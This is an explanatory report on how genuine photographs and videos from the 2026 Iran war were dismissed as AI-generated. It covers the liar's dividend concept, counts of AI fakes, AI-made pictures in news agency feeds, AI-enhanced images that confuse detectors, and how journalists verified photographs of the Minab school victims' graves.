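# Doubt about real footage during the 2026 Iran war

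## What happened in the war, and what is the liar's dividend?

During the 2026 Iran war, which began with joint US and Israeli air strikes on 28 February, people repeatedly dismissed genuine photographs and videos as generated by artificial intelligence (AI). *AI on the frontlines*, an article from the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), reports that five days into the war, fact-checkers at European public broadcasters were already finding that users shared fakes as real and also flagged real images as false. A common explanation for the disbelief in real images is the "liar's dividend", a phrase from a 2019 law review article. It means roughly that a person caught on camera can call the recording a fake, and that this excuse works better once everyone knows how good fakes have become. How well the idea fits this war is disputed.

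### The war, February to December 2026

The heavy fighting lasted less than six weeks. A long period of ceasefires, talks and smaller exchanges of fire followed, with no final peace agreement by early December.

- 28 February: The United States and Israel strike military and government targets across Iran. The strikes kill the supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, and other senior officials and commanders. Iran answers with missiles and drones against Israel, US bases and US-allied states in the region, and closes the Strait of Hormuz, a vital route for the world's oil.
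- By 9 March: Iran has announced that Khamenei's son Mojtaba will succeed him. The new leader stays out of sight. Karimi and Gambrell (2026), in *Iranians demand revenge at funeral ceremonies for supreme leader killed during war*, reported on 5 July that he had yet to appear at the ceremonies and was probably in hiding, reportedly with a wound from the strike that killed his father.
- 8 April: A two-week ceasefire begins, with Pakistan as mediator. Talks in Islamabad end on 12 April without a deal. On 21 April President Donald Trump extends the ceasefire indefinitely but keeps a US naval blockade in place.
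- 17 June: The two countries' presidents sign a memorandum that allows 60 days to negotiate final terms.
- 8 July: Fighting resumes. Within days Trump declares the ceasefire over while agreeing to go on talking, as Holland and Alashray (2026), in *Trump says US, Iran agree to continue talks but ceasefire over*, reported. By the middle of the month the two sides are trading what Brennan and El-Bawab (2026), in *US completes latest round of strikes*, call relatively limited strikes.
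- August: Trump halts the talks and tightens the blockade, according to Stephen N R, in *What’s next in Iran war?*
- 9 November: After heavy losses for Trump's party in the midterm elections, Salem (2026), in *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge*, reports new contacts and Trump's clearest hint so far that diplomacy could avert another major round of fighting.
- 7 December: The talks have stalled again. ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) describe continuing strikes, well below the intensity of the first weeks, along with a US blockade of Iran's ports and Iranian attacks on shipping.

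### Why outsiders depended on social media

Iran's government cut the country off from the global internet on the day the bombing began. In the first week, connectivity was around 1% of ordinary levels, according to measurements by the monitoring group NetBlocks cited by the German broadcaster DW, and it stayed near that level for weeks. A slow domestic network still offered a few basic services and state-controlled news. NetBlocks ranked the shutdown as the longest nationwide outage on record, the Australian broadcaster SBS (2026) reported. Iranians had already lived through a separate 20-day blackout in January, during mass protests. *The Internet as a Tool of Wartime Governance in Iran* (Amjadi, 2026) puts the wartime blackout at 88 days. Counted from 28 February, it lasted until late May, covering all of the heavy fighting and about seven weeks after the April ceasefire began.

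People who could still get a picture out took a legal risk. Index on Censorship's *Offline by decree* (2026) reports that Iranian authorities warned that anyone who shared photographs of bombed places might face prosecution for "collaborating with the enemy". Strict rules on what people may publish also discouraged witnesses in the United Arab Emirates, which Iranian missiles hit too. The EBU noted that some well-known Germans in Dubai deleted their own posts because they were unsure what the rules allowed.

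The Committee to Protect Journalists' *How Middle East journalists report during internet blackouts* (2026) describes a near-total internet shutdown that cut reporters off from sources and kept them from verifying "even the most basic facts". In The Journal's *State actors are behind much of the visual misinformation* (2026), Todd Helmus, who studies information operations at the research organisation RAND, said that Ukrainians had changed the course of their war by telling the world their own story while under attack, but that similar accounts from Iran were largely missing. The same article points out that such accounts could have helped the Iranian government as well as hurt it.

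People abroad turned to social media, where demand for news far exceeded the supply of verified information. Brookings' *Generative AI as a weapon of war in Iran* describes how false content circulates before credible information becomes available. Marc Owen Jones, who teaches media analytics at Northwestern University in Qatar, told Ward (2026), in *How misinformation and AI deepfakes on social media*, that worried people crave information and that what they find first is often false. The shortage also made real pictures harder to trust. A genuine photograph from inside Iran was likely to reach the outside world through state media, which many viewers distrusted, or through an account whose owner nobody could contact with questions.

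Some checking was still possible from a distance through open-source intelligence (OSINT), which means establishing facts from public material such as posts, maps and satellite pictures. Kate McDonald of the Irish broadcaster RTÉ used satellite images from 2 March to identify fresh damage at Iran's Natanz nuclear site, an airbase in Zahedan and the Ras Tanura oil refinery in Saudi Arabia. One of the main techniques is geolocation, which means finding where someone took a picture by matching what it shows with maps and satellite imagery. To geolocate the school in Minab that air strikes had destroyed, journalists in the EBU's network compared satellite imagery, eyewitness videos and two nearby Revolutionary Guard buildings with signs in Farsi. This work takes hours or days and isn't visible to someone who sees only the photograph. Satellite images can confirm that a building was destroyed,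 but they are little help in verifying a face or a voice.

An AI-enhanced image is a real photograph that someone has sharpened, enlarged or retouched with AI, which may add details the camera never recorded. A person who correctly spots traces of AI in such an image may still be wrong to conclude that the event never happened.

### How many fakes there were

The narrowest count of AI fakes comes from The New York Times. In *Cascade of A.I. Fakes About War With Iran Causes Chaos Online*, Thompson (2026) wrote on 13 March that the newspaper had identified over 110 unique AI-generated images and videos about the war from the previous two weeks. The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery disappears* adds that their combined audience ran to millions. *The AI Propaganda War* (2026), by Cyabra, a company that tracks disinformation on social media, counts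 more than 37,000 pieces of pro-Iran content on four platforms from 28 February to 7 March, with over 145 million views, 72% of them on TikTok. The report's summary calls all of this material AI-generated or manipulated, but its more detailed pages describe the same items only as content that promoted Iran's narrative and attribute just 18 million potential views to posts from fake accounts. The 145 million figure is therefore a poor guide to how many people saw an AI fake. Shayan Sardarizadeh of BBC Verify, the BBC's fact-checking team, said on 4 March, without citing a count, that the war "might have already broken the record" for AI-generated images and videos going viral during a conflict.

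These figures count fakes and views and do not measure trust. A view counts the same whether the viewer believed the clip, laughed at it or scrolled past, and none of the totals includes genuine images that people called fake. When experts discussed belief at the time, they mostly described people being too credulous. Dale's *Fake explosions, fake missiles, fake troops* quotes Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, as saying of the fakes that "people believe it and they're amplifying it". If Farid was right, a good part of the audience trusted war footage too much. The same people, or others, may also have refused to believe real pictures they disliked, but his remark is not evidence that they did.

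### The liar's dividend

The phrase "liar's dividend" comes from two American law professors, Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron. Their paper *Deep Fakes* (Chesney and Citron, 2019) surveys the harm that deepfakes might do. A deepfake is an image, video or recording made or altered with AI to pass for real. In nearly all the harms they list, somebody invents an event and persuades others that it took place. The last is "different in kind" because the liar denies something that did happen.

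Chesney and Citron describe two ways to use deepfake technology to deny the truth. An accused person might produce a doctored recording that seems to contradict the accusation. They think this is risky unless the press takes no interest and nobody on the other side has the skill to expose the fraud. The second way takes less effort because it requires no fake. The accused person claims that a genuine video supporting the accusation is a deepfake, and the audience is ready to entertain the idea because it has heard many warnings that videos can deceive. The liar's dividend is the benefit the liar gets from other people's fakes and warnings.

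They therefore argue that the dividend grows "in proportion to success in educating the public about the dangers of deep fakes". Taken literally, this means that every debunked clip and every lesson in spotting fakes makes the next false denial a little easier to believe. They also expect the effect to be uneven. People tend to accept information that pleases them and discount the rest, and knowing that deepfakes exist gives them a respectable reason to do so. A denial may therefore be enough if it gives the speaker's own supporters something to say, even if it doesn't convince the wider public.

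All this was a forecast, based on imagined cases and on research into how rumours and biases work. The article has no measurements of how audiences respond to such a denial, though researchers have since run experiments on that. The claim that the dividend grows in strict proportion to education looks especially doubtful as a general law, because good teaching might also help people recognise what is real.

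Chesney and Citron open their article with an example that they use for another purpose. In 2018 someone altered a picture of Emma González, a survivor of the school shooting in Parkland, Florida, so that she seemed to be tearing up the US Constitution instead of a shooting target. The damage was limited because the genuine image was already circulating widely and anyone could find it at its source, journalists were paying close attention, and the fakes were poor. In March 2026, a photograph from an Iranian town could also get plenty of attention, but fakes had become good and the blackout often made the source unreachable. A false denial is harder to refute when nobody can quickly produce the original or find the person who took it.

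People now use "liar's dividend" loosely for almost any doubt about a real image, and that runs together at least three different things.

Chesney and Citron's idea of the liar's dividend involves a deliberate lie, in which someone who knows that a recording is genuine calls it fake to escape blame or embarrassment. To show that this happened, one must show that the claim was false and convenient, and also have some reason to think that the speaker knew it was false. In wartime, outsiders seldom have such a reason.

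A false AI accusation, meaning a claim that a genuine image or video was made by AI, can come from a liar or from someone who is simply wrong, and the two can look exactly the same on screen. Social media users asked Grok, the chatbot built into X, about a real image of the destruction in Minab, and for hours its output wrongly identified the image as old. Many who repeated this may well have thought they were being responsible by checking. The claim in that case was that the image was old, but false claims that AI made an image spread in the same way. Knowing who benefits doesn't show whether such a claim is a lie or a mistake, because a government under suspicion gains as much from a stranger's sincere error as from its own spokesman's lie.

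A general loss of confidence would mean that people believe real footage less than they used to, whoever posts it and whatever it shows, even if nobody has called it fake. In Chesney and Citron's account, this scepticism makes it plausible when a liar calls real footage fake, and the spread of deepfakes reduces trust further. But a politician can lie about a video without persuading anyone, and trust can fall in a month when nobody important lies. Measuring such a loss requires surveys or experiments that include real images, preferably some conducted before the war, because disbelief builds up slowly and part of the doubt about the first pictures from Iran was probably older than the war.

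## Why were many viewers already prepared to disbelieve real images?

By March 2026, part of the audience had already watched people call genuine images fake, first in Gaza, then during Israel's twelve-day war with Iran in June 2025 and again during the Iranian protests of January 2026. Viewers had also learned that governments, and even established newsrooms, could show them misleading pictures. Accounts of these episodes don't measure how much each added to the later disbelief, but they help show which doubts were well founded.

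### False accusations in Gaza

In May 2025 Saeed Ismail, a 22-year-old who had fled his home in northern Gaza, posted a photograph of himself on the social network Bluesky while raising money to feed his family. A user called Rev. Howard Arson, who had over 20,000 followers, noticed two odd words woven into Ismail's blanket, "pealistic" and "spfcation". Image generators often garble writing, and Arson suspected that a scammer had invented Ismail with AI. Gizmodo confirmed that Ismail exists, and reported in *The Rise of AI Is Making Life Even Harder for Real People* that he had walked around his room on a video call, shown the view from the window and sent his identity card. The blanket came from a local market. Alimardani and Rigot (2026) point out in *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* that mass-produced textiles often carry misspelt English as decoration.

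Arson seems to have been sincere. Arson took the claim down, while remaining sceptical, and told Gizmodo about an earlier mistake of the same kind. It concerned a Gazan woman whose sandals bore a jumble of English letters, and Arson later found the same sandals in a Libyan shop's listing from June 2022. Arson's explanation was that people who see half real and half synthetic material in one place come to expect the same mixture everywhere. The fear of fraud also had some basis. Bluesky said it had found single individuals running hundreds of accounts, some of them to exploit sympathy for people in a crisis.

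Someone altered a real photograph from Gaza's Al-Shifa hospital to make it look fake. Mahmoud Shalha photographed two wounded men there on 1 April 2024, after Israeli troops withdrew. An unknown person added a third leg to one of them, and accounts then shared the result as proof that Palestinians were faking their injuries, some saying with AI. Extra limbs are a well-known fault of AI images, so the added leg looked like a mistake by Palestinian forgers. Shalha confirmed the alteration to the Palestinian fact-checkers at Tahaqaq (*As part of the “Pallywood” campaign… Israeli accounts share the image*). Shah (2024), writing for Logically Facts, found the same man, with two legs, in an Al Jazeera video. Shah concluded that the forger had used ordinary editing tools and not AI, while Alimardani and Rigot say that it was AI. With either tool, whoever added the leg knew that the original was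 real, so this case is much closer to the liar's dividend than Ismail's is.

Supporters of the Palestinians made a similar mistake. Also in May 2025, the Gaza Humanitarian Foundation, an aid operation with US and Israeli backing, released a video of people queuing and cheering for food, and many viewers called it AI-generated. Hany Farid found no sign that it was. Alimardani and Rigot argue that viewers were right to distrust the foundation and its cheerful picture of the aid site, but that the footage was real.

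### The June 2025 war

When Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, the staff of Factnameh, an Iranian fact-checking organisation based in Canada, expected the usual flood of old pictures with new captions. They found none that day, according to Factnameh's *The First AI War*. Iranians were posting plenty of graphic pictures of their own, and people were falsely labelling authentic photographs from Tehran as fake. Some insisted that a picture of a corpse in the rubble came from Syria. That accusation had nothing to do with AI, so part of the habit of dismissing real images was older than the technology.

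AI fakes followed within a day, once Iran had fired back. They included pictures of Israeli F-35 fighters that Iran had supposedly shot down. Iranian state television dropped the F-35 story on 10 July, blaming a "Zionist psychological operation". In the GIJN interview *How BBC Experts Confirmed Hundreds Killed in Iran’s Protest Crackdown*, Shayan Sardarizadeh of BBC Verify called this the first major conflict in which he saw people produce more misinformation with AI than by older methods. Later, a video appeared of an Israeli rocket hitting a busy Tehran street and throwing cars into the air. Factnameh considered it authentic, but many people online dismissed it as AI and government propaganda. Factnameh calls this mood "hyper-cynicism", based on examples rather than a survey.

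Specialists could disagree too. *Iran-Israel AI War Propaganda Is a Warning to the World* (Alimardani and Gregory, 2025) discusses a clip, possibly the same one, of a strike in Tehran's Tajrish district, which Iranian state media circulated. Some of the detection tools and experts available to the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, a service run by the human rights group WITNESS, found signs of AI in the clip, while BBC Verify and Farid found nothing conclusive. The clip was a recording of a security camera's screen and lacked metadata, the technical details that a camera stores with a file, so the specialists had little else to examine. Viewers who suspected the clip therefore had some expert support, although nobody seriously disputed the strike or the deaths.

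Israeli officials also gave people reason for suspicion. Israel's foreign minister posted a video of a neat explosion opening the gates of Evin prison in Tehran. The BBC and Sky News were among the outlets that shared it, but Alimardani and Gregory judge that it was probably generated with AI from still pictures in a 2021 article. Israel really had bombed the prison, but the attack was far from neat and killed prisoners, visitors and people nearby.

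For people in Iran, distrust could be dangerous. Alimardani and Rigot write that some Iranians, after decades of official lies, assumed the government was inventing or inflating the death toll until they saw the consequences for themselves. They add that many distrusted Israel's evacuation warnings by default. The warnings were vague or wrong about the area, or arrived in the middle of the night during a communications blackout, and fake emergency alerts circulated alongside them.

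An example in the earlier article only partly fits this account. A resident of Tehran's Sattar Khan neighbourhood told WITNESS that "Israel has nothing to do with us", a few days after Israeli strikes killed the 23-year-old poet Parnia Abbasi and her family in the same neighbourhood. Alimardani and Gregory blame state news, which had played down the bombing, and Israeli messages about precision strikes. On that reading, the resident had believed reassuring propaganda rather than simply refused to believe bad news. Some people probably did the first and others the second, but neither article estimates how many.

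### The protests of January 2026

Iran's authorities cut the internet on 8 January 2026, after twelve days of growing protests, and their security forces killed thousands of people. AP's *Deaths from Iran’s crackdown on protests has surpassed 7,000, activists say* (2026) reports that the US-based Human Rights Activists News Agency counted at least 7,002 deaths, while the government counted 3,117. A UN mission later concluded that the killings took place "on a massive scale in all provinces", according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026).

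Few pictures of this reached the outside world. Sardarizadeh told GIJN that the flow of videos almost stopped, except for those sent during brief periods when some Iranians could connect or through a small number of illegal satellite terminals. Guards at checkpoints searched phones and detained people who had protest footage. WITNESS received photographs of blood on a pavement in Shiraz that show only the ground. Alimardani and Rigot explain that anyone who raised a phone higher risked being seen. Such photographs are among the hardest to verify because they contain almost nothing to match with a map.

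Verification sometimes succeeded. BBC Verify obtained 392 photographs from a mortuary in south Tehran and identified 326 separate bodies in them. Its journalists had already verified a video from inside the building, and they compared the surroundings in the photographs with it. Many bodies had a slip of paper dated 9 January, which fitted the two worst nights of shooting. The journalists could read 28 names, and by publication they had matched five with names of the dead on social media. Eurovision News Spotlight's *Iran crackdown* (2026) reports that Spotlight's team verified further videos from Kahrizak, a forensic centre near Tehran.

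Meanwhile, fakes filled the gap. Chopra (2026) reported in *AI-created Iran protest videos gain traction* that the monitoring company NewsGuard had found seven AI videos of the protests, from both supporters and opponents of the government, with about 3.5 million views in total. Those can't have been more than a small part of what was circulating. DW's *Fact check* (2026) on the protests describes a video of a night march lit by mobile phones, which a woman made with AI and openly labeled as AI-made on Instagram. Her post alone had over 60 million views, and many people who copied the video left out her explanation.

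State media broadcast government rallies, and users searched the footage for faults. In a clip that the state broadcaster presented as aerial film of a Tehran rally, the wind blew the reporter's hair but didn't seem to move his clothes or microphone. Users on X attached a note saying that the broadcaster had apparently filmed him in front of a green screen. The reporter defended the film in a second video, in which some viewers found more inconsistencies. Others complained that the trees in another rally video were too green for January. Iran International's *Iran state media rally video draws online doubts* (2026), from a London-based channel critical of the Iranian government, reports these suspicions but doesn't establish that the aerial clip was doctored.

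Some rally footage was fake. DW examined a video of a huge pro-government crowd in which a person seems to emerge from a flag, and judged it to be digitally generated. But DW found that genuine pictures of these rallies were easier to authenticate than protest footage, because the rallies were held openly and international photo agencies covered them. Farhad Souzanchi, the editor of Factnameh, said the government had arranged the gatherings and supplied placards and transport. Viewers could therefore reject the rallies as a measure of public opinion without believing that the crowds were computer-generated.

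### How SalamPix's pictures reached newsrooms

In early March 2026 the Dutch news agency ANP removed about 1,000 pictures of Iran from its database, all from the Iranian photo agency SalamPix. SalamPix supplied the French agency Abaca Press, which passed the pictures to ANP and to the German agencies dpa Picture Alliance, ddp and Imago. Newspapers and broadcasters got them from these agencies. Baig and Kietzmann (2026), in *Fact check*, report that the broadcaster RTL Nieuws had used three AI-made pictures and Der Spiegel at least one. Their employer, DW, had also used SalamPix pictures. It removed them all and added corrections to the articles.

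The checks failed because agencies mostly vet suppliers rather than individual pictures. ANP handles around 60,000 images a day from 129 partners, according to Kaptur's *A Question of Trust*, a commentary on the photo industry. Once an agency accepts a supplier, its customers generally treat whatever that supplier sends as already checked. German law generally allows publishers to rely on recognised agencies until they have a concrete reason for doubt. A tip from the Belgian agency Belga eventually led ANP to run its own tests.

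Careful viewers might have recognized some of these pictures as fake. In one said to show a missile strike on Tehran, the writing on a wall and a car is not in any real language, and the walls of a building bulge. Another, with a caption about security forces firing on protesters on 8 January, shows a gunman with mismatched feet and part of one hand missing.

The German forensics company Neuramancer tested five suspect SalamPix images for Der Spiegel. The Decoder's *Iranian propaganda images made with AI end up in major German media* reports that the company classified three as probably AI-generated: an aerial view of an Iranian aircraft carrier, a portrait of Ali Khamenei with his son Mojtaba, and an embassy building in Niger. A fourth, of an explosion in Tehran, carried traces of an AI image tool, while the fifth, of Iranian schoolgirls, showed no signs of AI. The 1,000 pictures that ANP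 withdrew therefore probably included some genuine photographs.

An Iranian photographer admitted supplying pictures from a Revolutionary Guards platform without labelling them. This suggests propaganda, but that doesn't explain all the fakes, because a picture of security forces shooting at protesters hardly serves the Guards. Carelessness or money may account for some of them. The Decoder reports that Abaca's chief executive acknowledged sloppy work at SalamPix.

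### How AI changed a real photograph of a US pilot

On 1 or 2 March, depending on the account, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15s. All six crew members ejected safely. A picture of one of them kneeling in front of a Kuwaiti man soon spread, and some news organisations published it. AFP's *AI-enhanced images of real events distort view of US-Israel war on Iran* (2026) traces the picture's origin.

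AFP found a blurry photograph on Telegram that is probably the original. It shows the same scene from the same angle, with little detail in the pilot's face. AI detectors (programs that estimate whether AI made an image) classified it as real. A video of the encounter had circulated on 2 March, and satellite imagery confirmed the location.

Someone then apparently used Google's AI to sharpen the photograph. A blurry file doesn't contain enough information to reconstruct a sharp face, so the software has to add plausible features. The new version had crisp skin and clothing, but the added detail mistakenly gave the pilot four fingers on each hand.

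Google's tools also put an invisible watermark called SynthID into everything that people make or modify with them, according to Annie Lab (2026), a Hong Kong fact-checking project. A SynthID detector will therefore respond to the sharpened photograph just as it would to a wholly invented one. Detectors that look for statistical traces of AI have a similar problem, because AI produced much of the photograph's visible detail. Either kind of detector can correctly find AI in the file without establishing whether the pilot ever knelt there.

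Fact-checkers didn't agree on what to call the picture. Christensen rated it fake in the Snopes check *Fake image of man in Kuwait confronting crashed US fighter pilot*, because Snopes applies that word to AI-enhanced images even if they derive from authentic ones. Snopes hadn't been able to verify the blurry photograph or the video. The rule is defensible, since people shouldn't trust invented detail, but a reader who saw only the verdict could easily conclude that nobody had found a pilot in Kuwait.

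Enhancement can also change what a picture shows. After Iranian strikes near Erbil airport in Iraq on 1 March, users shared an image of an enormous blaze. AFP found SynthID in it, then found the original, which shows a far smaller fire and column of smoke. Sardarizadeh had warned about this in January, when people were sharpening protest footage to make it more shareable. He advised them to leave even low-resolution pictures alone because the software might alter the facts.

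### The Tehran Times and the White House

The Tehran Times, a state-aligned English-language newspaper, posted two satellite pictures on X that supposedly showed an American radar in Qatar before and after an Iranian attack destroyed it. The pictures actually showed a base in Bahrain. DW's *Fact check* (2026) on satellite images matched the "before" picture with a Google Earth image of 10 February 2025, which showed vehicles in the same positions. The "after" picture was an AI-altered version of the same scene, and AFP reported in the Taipei Times (2026) that a row of cars in it was exactly where it had been a year earlier. In June 2025 the newspaper had already posted an AI video of a ruined Tel Aviv, taken from a TikTok account that specialises in imaginary destruction.

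Yet Iran had attacked the base in Bahrain, and satellite pictures from Planet Labs and Airbus show real damage there. The newspaper had illustrated a real attack with a fake image and placed it in the wrong country. Viewers had little chance of sorting this out for themselves, because few people know what damage looks like from orbit and commercial providers had restricted public access to high-resolution images during the war. One account on X added to the confusion by posing as MizarVision, a real Chinese satellite-intelligence company, and posting invented fires at Qatari oil installations.

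The White House also mixed real war footage with fiction. On 4 March it posted a one-minute video that opens with an animated scene from the game *Call of Duty* and cuts to real strikes on Iran, without marking where the game ends. Within two days it had posted others, including one that mixed strikes with clips from superhero films, *Top Gun* and *Braveheart*, and another that put "wasted", the word *Grand Theft Auto* displays when the player's character dies, over a real strike on what looked like a truck. When asked about the videos, the White House celebrated the military's success and didn't address the mixing (Stoddart, 2026, *White House posts so-called 'hype' videos combining real Iran war footage*). Experts told Reuters that the campaign was aimed mainly at young men, in a report carried by Interaksyon as *SpongeBob, Iron Man and Call of Duty* (2026).

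These videos gave viewers less reason for suspicion than the Tehran Times picture did, because the strikes in them were real and most of the intended audience would recognise the games. They may still have made real footage look less real, especially to viewers who knew that Iranian state-affiliated accounts had used scenes from the military simulator *Arma 3* in June 2025 to claim that jets had been shot down. Stoddart's report contains no evidence of that effect.

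### Which doubts were reasonable?

A viewer in March 2026 had good reason to doubt a dramatic picture from an unknown account, a satellite image with no identifiable provider, or fine detail in a suspiciously sharp photograph. Captions from Iranian state media also deserved doubt. RFE/RL, a US-funded broadcaster, documented that state television had shown unrelated old missile footage on the first day of the 2025 war. ASL19's *A War of Narratives Powered by AI* (2026) reports that Ali Larijani, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, claimed without basis early in the 2026 war that over 500 American soldiers had died. It also notes that AI content was not confined to one side.

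Agency photographs were a different case. BVPA's *Vertrauen in visuelle Informationen sichern* (2026), a position paper from the German picture agencies' association, describes isolated cases of manipulated or AI-generated images reaching the press. The association has an interest in calling such cases isolated, but the figures are consistent with its claim. Even if all the withdrawn SalamPix pictures had been fake, they would have equalled less than 2% of the pictures ANP handles in a day. The proportion among pictures from Iran must have been higher, but nobody has published it. A survey that Kaptur cites found that 23.6% of media outlets had unintentionally published AI-generated content, but that figure includes any outlet that did so even once.

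These proportions matter because they change how strongly an odd detail suggests that an image is fake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that garbled writing appears in half of all AI images and in 1% of real photographs, on objects like the blankets and sandals in Gaza. If half the pictures in a feed are AI-made, a picture with garbled writing is about 98% likely to be AI-made. If only one picture in a thousand is AI-made, that likelihood falls to about 5%. Arson's reasoning about the blanket, which was sound for a feed full of fakes, was badly wrong for one that was mostly real.

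A picture from a distrusted source could still be real. SalamPix had supplied at least one picture that passed the forensic test, and Abaca also distributed authentic photographs of a strike on Niloofar Square in Tehran, as Tech Policy Press' *How AI Content Detection Is Being Weaponized in the Iran War* reports. A photographer working for a state-affiliated Iranian outlet took the Niloofar Square photographs.

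The least reasonable inference was that an event had been invented because a picture of it was faulty. In April 2026 a pro-Israel commentator posted an image of blood-soaked streets in Tehran as a scene from the January massacres. Full Fact judged the image very likely AI-generated in *Fake image of people cleaning blood off street in Iran shared online*, and stated in the same article that the authorities had killed thousands of people in January. Alimardani and Rigot argue that exposing such a fake helps the Iranian government cast doubt on all records of the killings. That would work only on people who treat one fake image as evidence against the mortuary photographs, which BBC Verify had independently authenticated three months earlier.

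## What happened to the real photographs from Minab?

The best-documented case of people doubting real images during the war concerns Minab, a town in southern Iran where missiles destroyed an elementary school on the first day. A few days later, Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of graves for the victims. Some people said it was AI-generated and others said it came from Indonesia, but checks disproved both claims.

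### The strike on the school

According to Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026), US officials said the air strikes across Iran began at 9.45 a.m. local time on 28 February, and the provincial governor said the Shajareh Tayyebeh school was hit an hour later. Fooziyeh Zakeri, a teacher who survived, put the strike later, at about 11.16, in an account included in the casualty record of Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian deaths in war. Zakeri recalled being in the schoolyard with a group of preschoolers when the first missile hit the steps. A second hit the building less than a minute later. Staff had already begun phoning parents because war had broken out, but many families had half an hour or less to collect their children.

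Iran's reported death toll changed repeatedly. State media reported 40 deaths within hours and 168 within days, and the Iranian Red Crescent reported 175. On 9 April the county prosecutor lowered the official toll from 168 to 156. The new total consisted of 120 students, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and an unborn child. By 8 October Airwars had identified at least 157 dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. The figure of 168 was therefore probably about a dozen too high, but not fabricated.

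At first nobody accepted responsibility. An Israeli military spokesman said he knew of no Israeli operation in the area, and Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, said the US was investigating. NPR's *Satellite images show Iran school strike hit more buildings than earlier reported* (2026) reported signs of a precise attack on a Revolutionary Guard compound beside the school. Older images show that the school building was part of the compound until a wall separated the two, sometime between 2013 and 2016. Jeffrey Lewis, a specialist in satellite imagery, thought American planners might have failed to update their target list.

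Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* reported that four of five munitions experts who watched a video of a missile hitting the compound thought it was probably a Tomahawk, an American cruise missile. President Trump suggested on 9 March that Iran might have Tomahawks too, but no US official has offered evidence for this.

By May, The New York Times was reporting, citing US officials, that the military's own investigation had found the United States responsible (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). Bloomberg described the unpublished findings in September. According to a summary by Erfan (2026, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*), the investigators blamed outdated intelligence, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI. *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind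 US strike* (2026), from Iran's state broadcaster PressTV, stresses that officials involved in the investigation said the US had known within hours that it was responsible, a point that suits Iran. The public still has no official report, though lawmakers demanded its release in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Bloomberg reported in mid-October that it would not be released until after the 3 November elections at the earliest, according to Crust News (2026, *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms*).

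In the first days, Iranian opposition outlets blamed Iran's government for the strike, AFP (2026) reported. New Lines Magazine's *Investigation Debunks Claims IRGC Bombed Iranian School* (2026) rejected that claim by 2 March. One picture that supposedly showed the misfired Iranian missile had snow-capped mountains that don't fit the landscape around Minab. It also showed a dental clinic in Zanjan, more than 1,300 kilometres away, according to Thai PBS's *Images of alleged IRGC missile on Minab’s school*. People who blamed Iran still accepted that a missile had hit the school, while those who called the graves fake cast doubt on the deaths themselves.

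### The photograph and its accusers

The aerial photograph shows heavy machines digging rows of graves in a burial ground. Abbas Araghchi, the foreign minister, posted it on X and wrote that the graves were for "more than 160 innocent young girls". That was inaccurate. According to the prosecutor's later figures, the students killed were 47 girls and 73 boys, and nearly all the other victims were adults.

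In India, the picture became part of a political quarrel. Supriya Shrinate, a spokesperson for the opposition Congress party, shared it on 3 March. Shashank Shekhar Jha, a lawyer and influencer who supports the governing BJP, replied that it showed Indonesia during Covid. Jha's reply had over 600,000 views and 3,000 reshares by the time Alt News, an Indian fact-checking site, wrote about it. On 4 March, Jha posted the same sentence in reply to the journalist Rajdeep Sardesai, who had shared a different photograph of the same burial ground.

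The false AI accusations came mainly from Iranians abroad. Mahsa Alimardani, who works for WITNESS, and Rigot write that some opposition accounts in the diaspora immediately began labelling Araghchi's photograph as AI-generated. In the Reuters Institute's *Trolling, memes and deepfakes* (2026), Alimardani says that such accounts dismissed verified images of Minab's victims as AI-made or recycled purely because of how they looked, a method she summarises as "just vibes". They objected that the lighting was too good or that the scene resembled a performance.

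The appearance of this photograph was a poor guide to whether it was real. Machines that cut identical holes in straight rows can produce what looks like a copied digital pattern, and an aerial view shows few of the small details, such as hands and faces, that people usually check for signs of AI.

Alimardani doesn't estimate how many accounts accused the picture of being AI-generated or how many people saw that accusation. Only Jha's accusation has a known audience, and it didn't mention AI. It is good evidence that a bare denial of a real photograph could reach many people in March 2026, but it doesn't show how much fear of AI contributed. The two accusations also contradict each other, since a picture that AI had just produced could not also be a photograph from the pandemic.

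### How journalists checked it

Alt News and Reuters published the most useful checks. Put in order, they show how much each kind of evidence can prove.

1. Alt News first ran a reverse image search, which looks for other copies of a picture online. It led to Araghchi's post, which carries the date 2 March in one place and 3 March in another, probably because of time zones. Had the photograph come from the pandemic, an older copy might well have turned up, and Jha's posts didn't offer one.
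2. Alt News then found the photograph on Reuters' website, with the date 2 March and a caption about graves for victims of "a reported strike on a school in Minab". This copy shows that the picture existed by that day. It doesn't add an independent witness, because Reuters credited Iranian sources for the image.
3. Iran's embassy in India had posted four photographs of the burial site, including the one Sardesai shared. Several views of one place give a checker more to compare, and a forger has to keep them all consistent. But the four pictures came from the same government as the first.
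4. Alt News compared one of the embassy's pictures with the image of Minab's cemetery on Google Maps, and they matched. This geolocation rules out Indonesia. It leaves the date open, and someone could in principle have used AI to add graves to a real view of the cemetery.
5. Reuters analysed satellite data that detect disturbed ground, whether from collapsed buildings, fires or landslides. In the days after the strike, the analysis showed a major disturbance at the town cemetery. Reuters dates the burials to 2 March and describes row after row of 20 rectangular holes.

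The satellite data are the strongest evidence because they don't depend on anything the Iranian government published. Together with the geolocation, they make it very unlikely that either accusation is true. Airwars has also collected other photographs of the graves and a video of the burials.

These checks established where and when the digging took place, but not how many people were buried there. Eikdar (2026), in *What Happened at the Bombed School in Minab?*, wrote on 5 March that the pictures didn't appear to be AI-generated but showed far fewer than a hundred graves, although officials were claiming 168 dead. It was fair to question this gap, and part of the explanation may be that many bodies weren't yet ready for burial. Eikdar cites an official statement that only 99 of the dead had been fully identified, and Airwars quotes a parliamentary spokesman who said that about 40% of the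 bodies were unidentifiable at first. At least one child's funeral took place a month later.

Eikdar also asked why so many boys were among the victims at a girls' school. Airwars quotes an Iranian news agency as saying that the boys used the ground floor and the girls the floor above.

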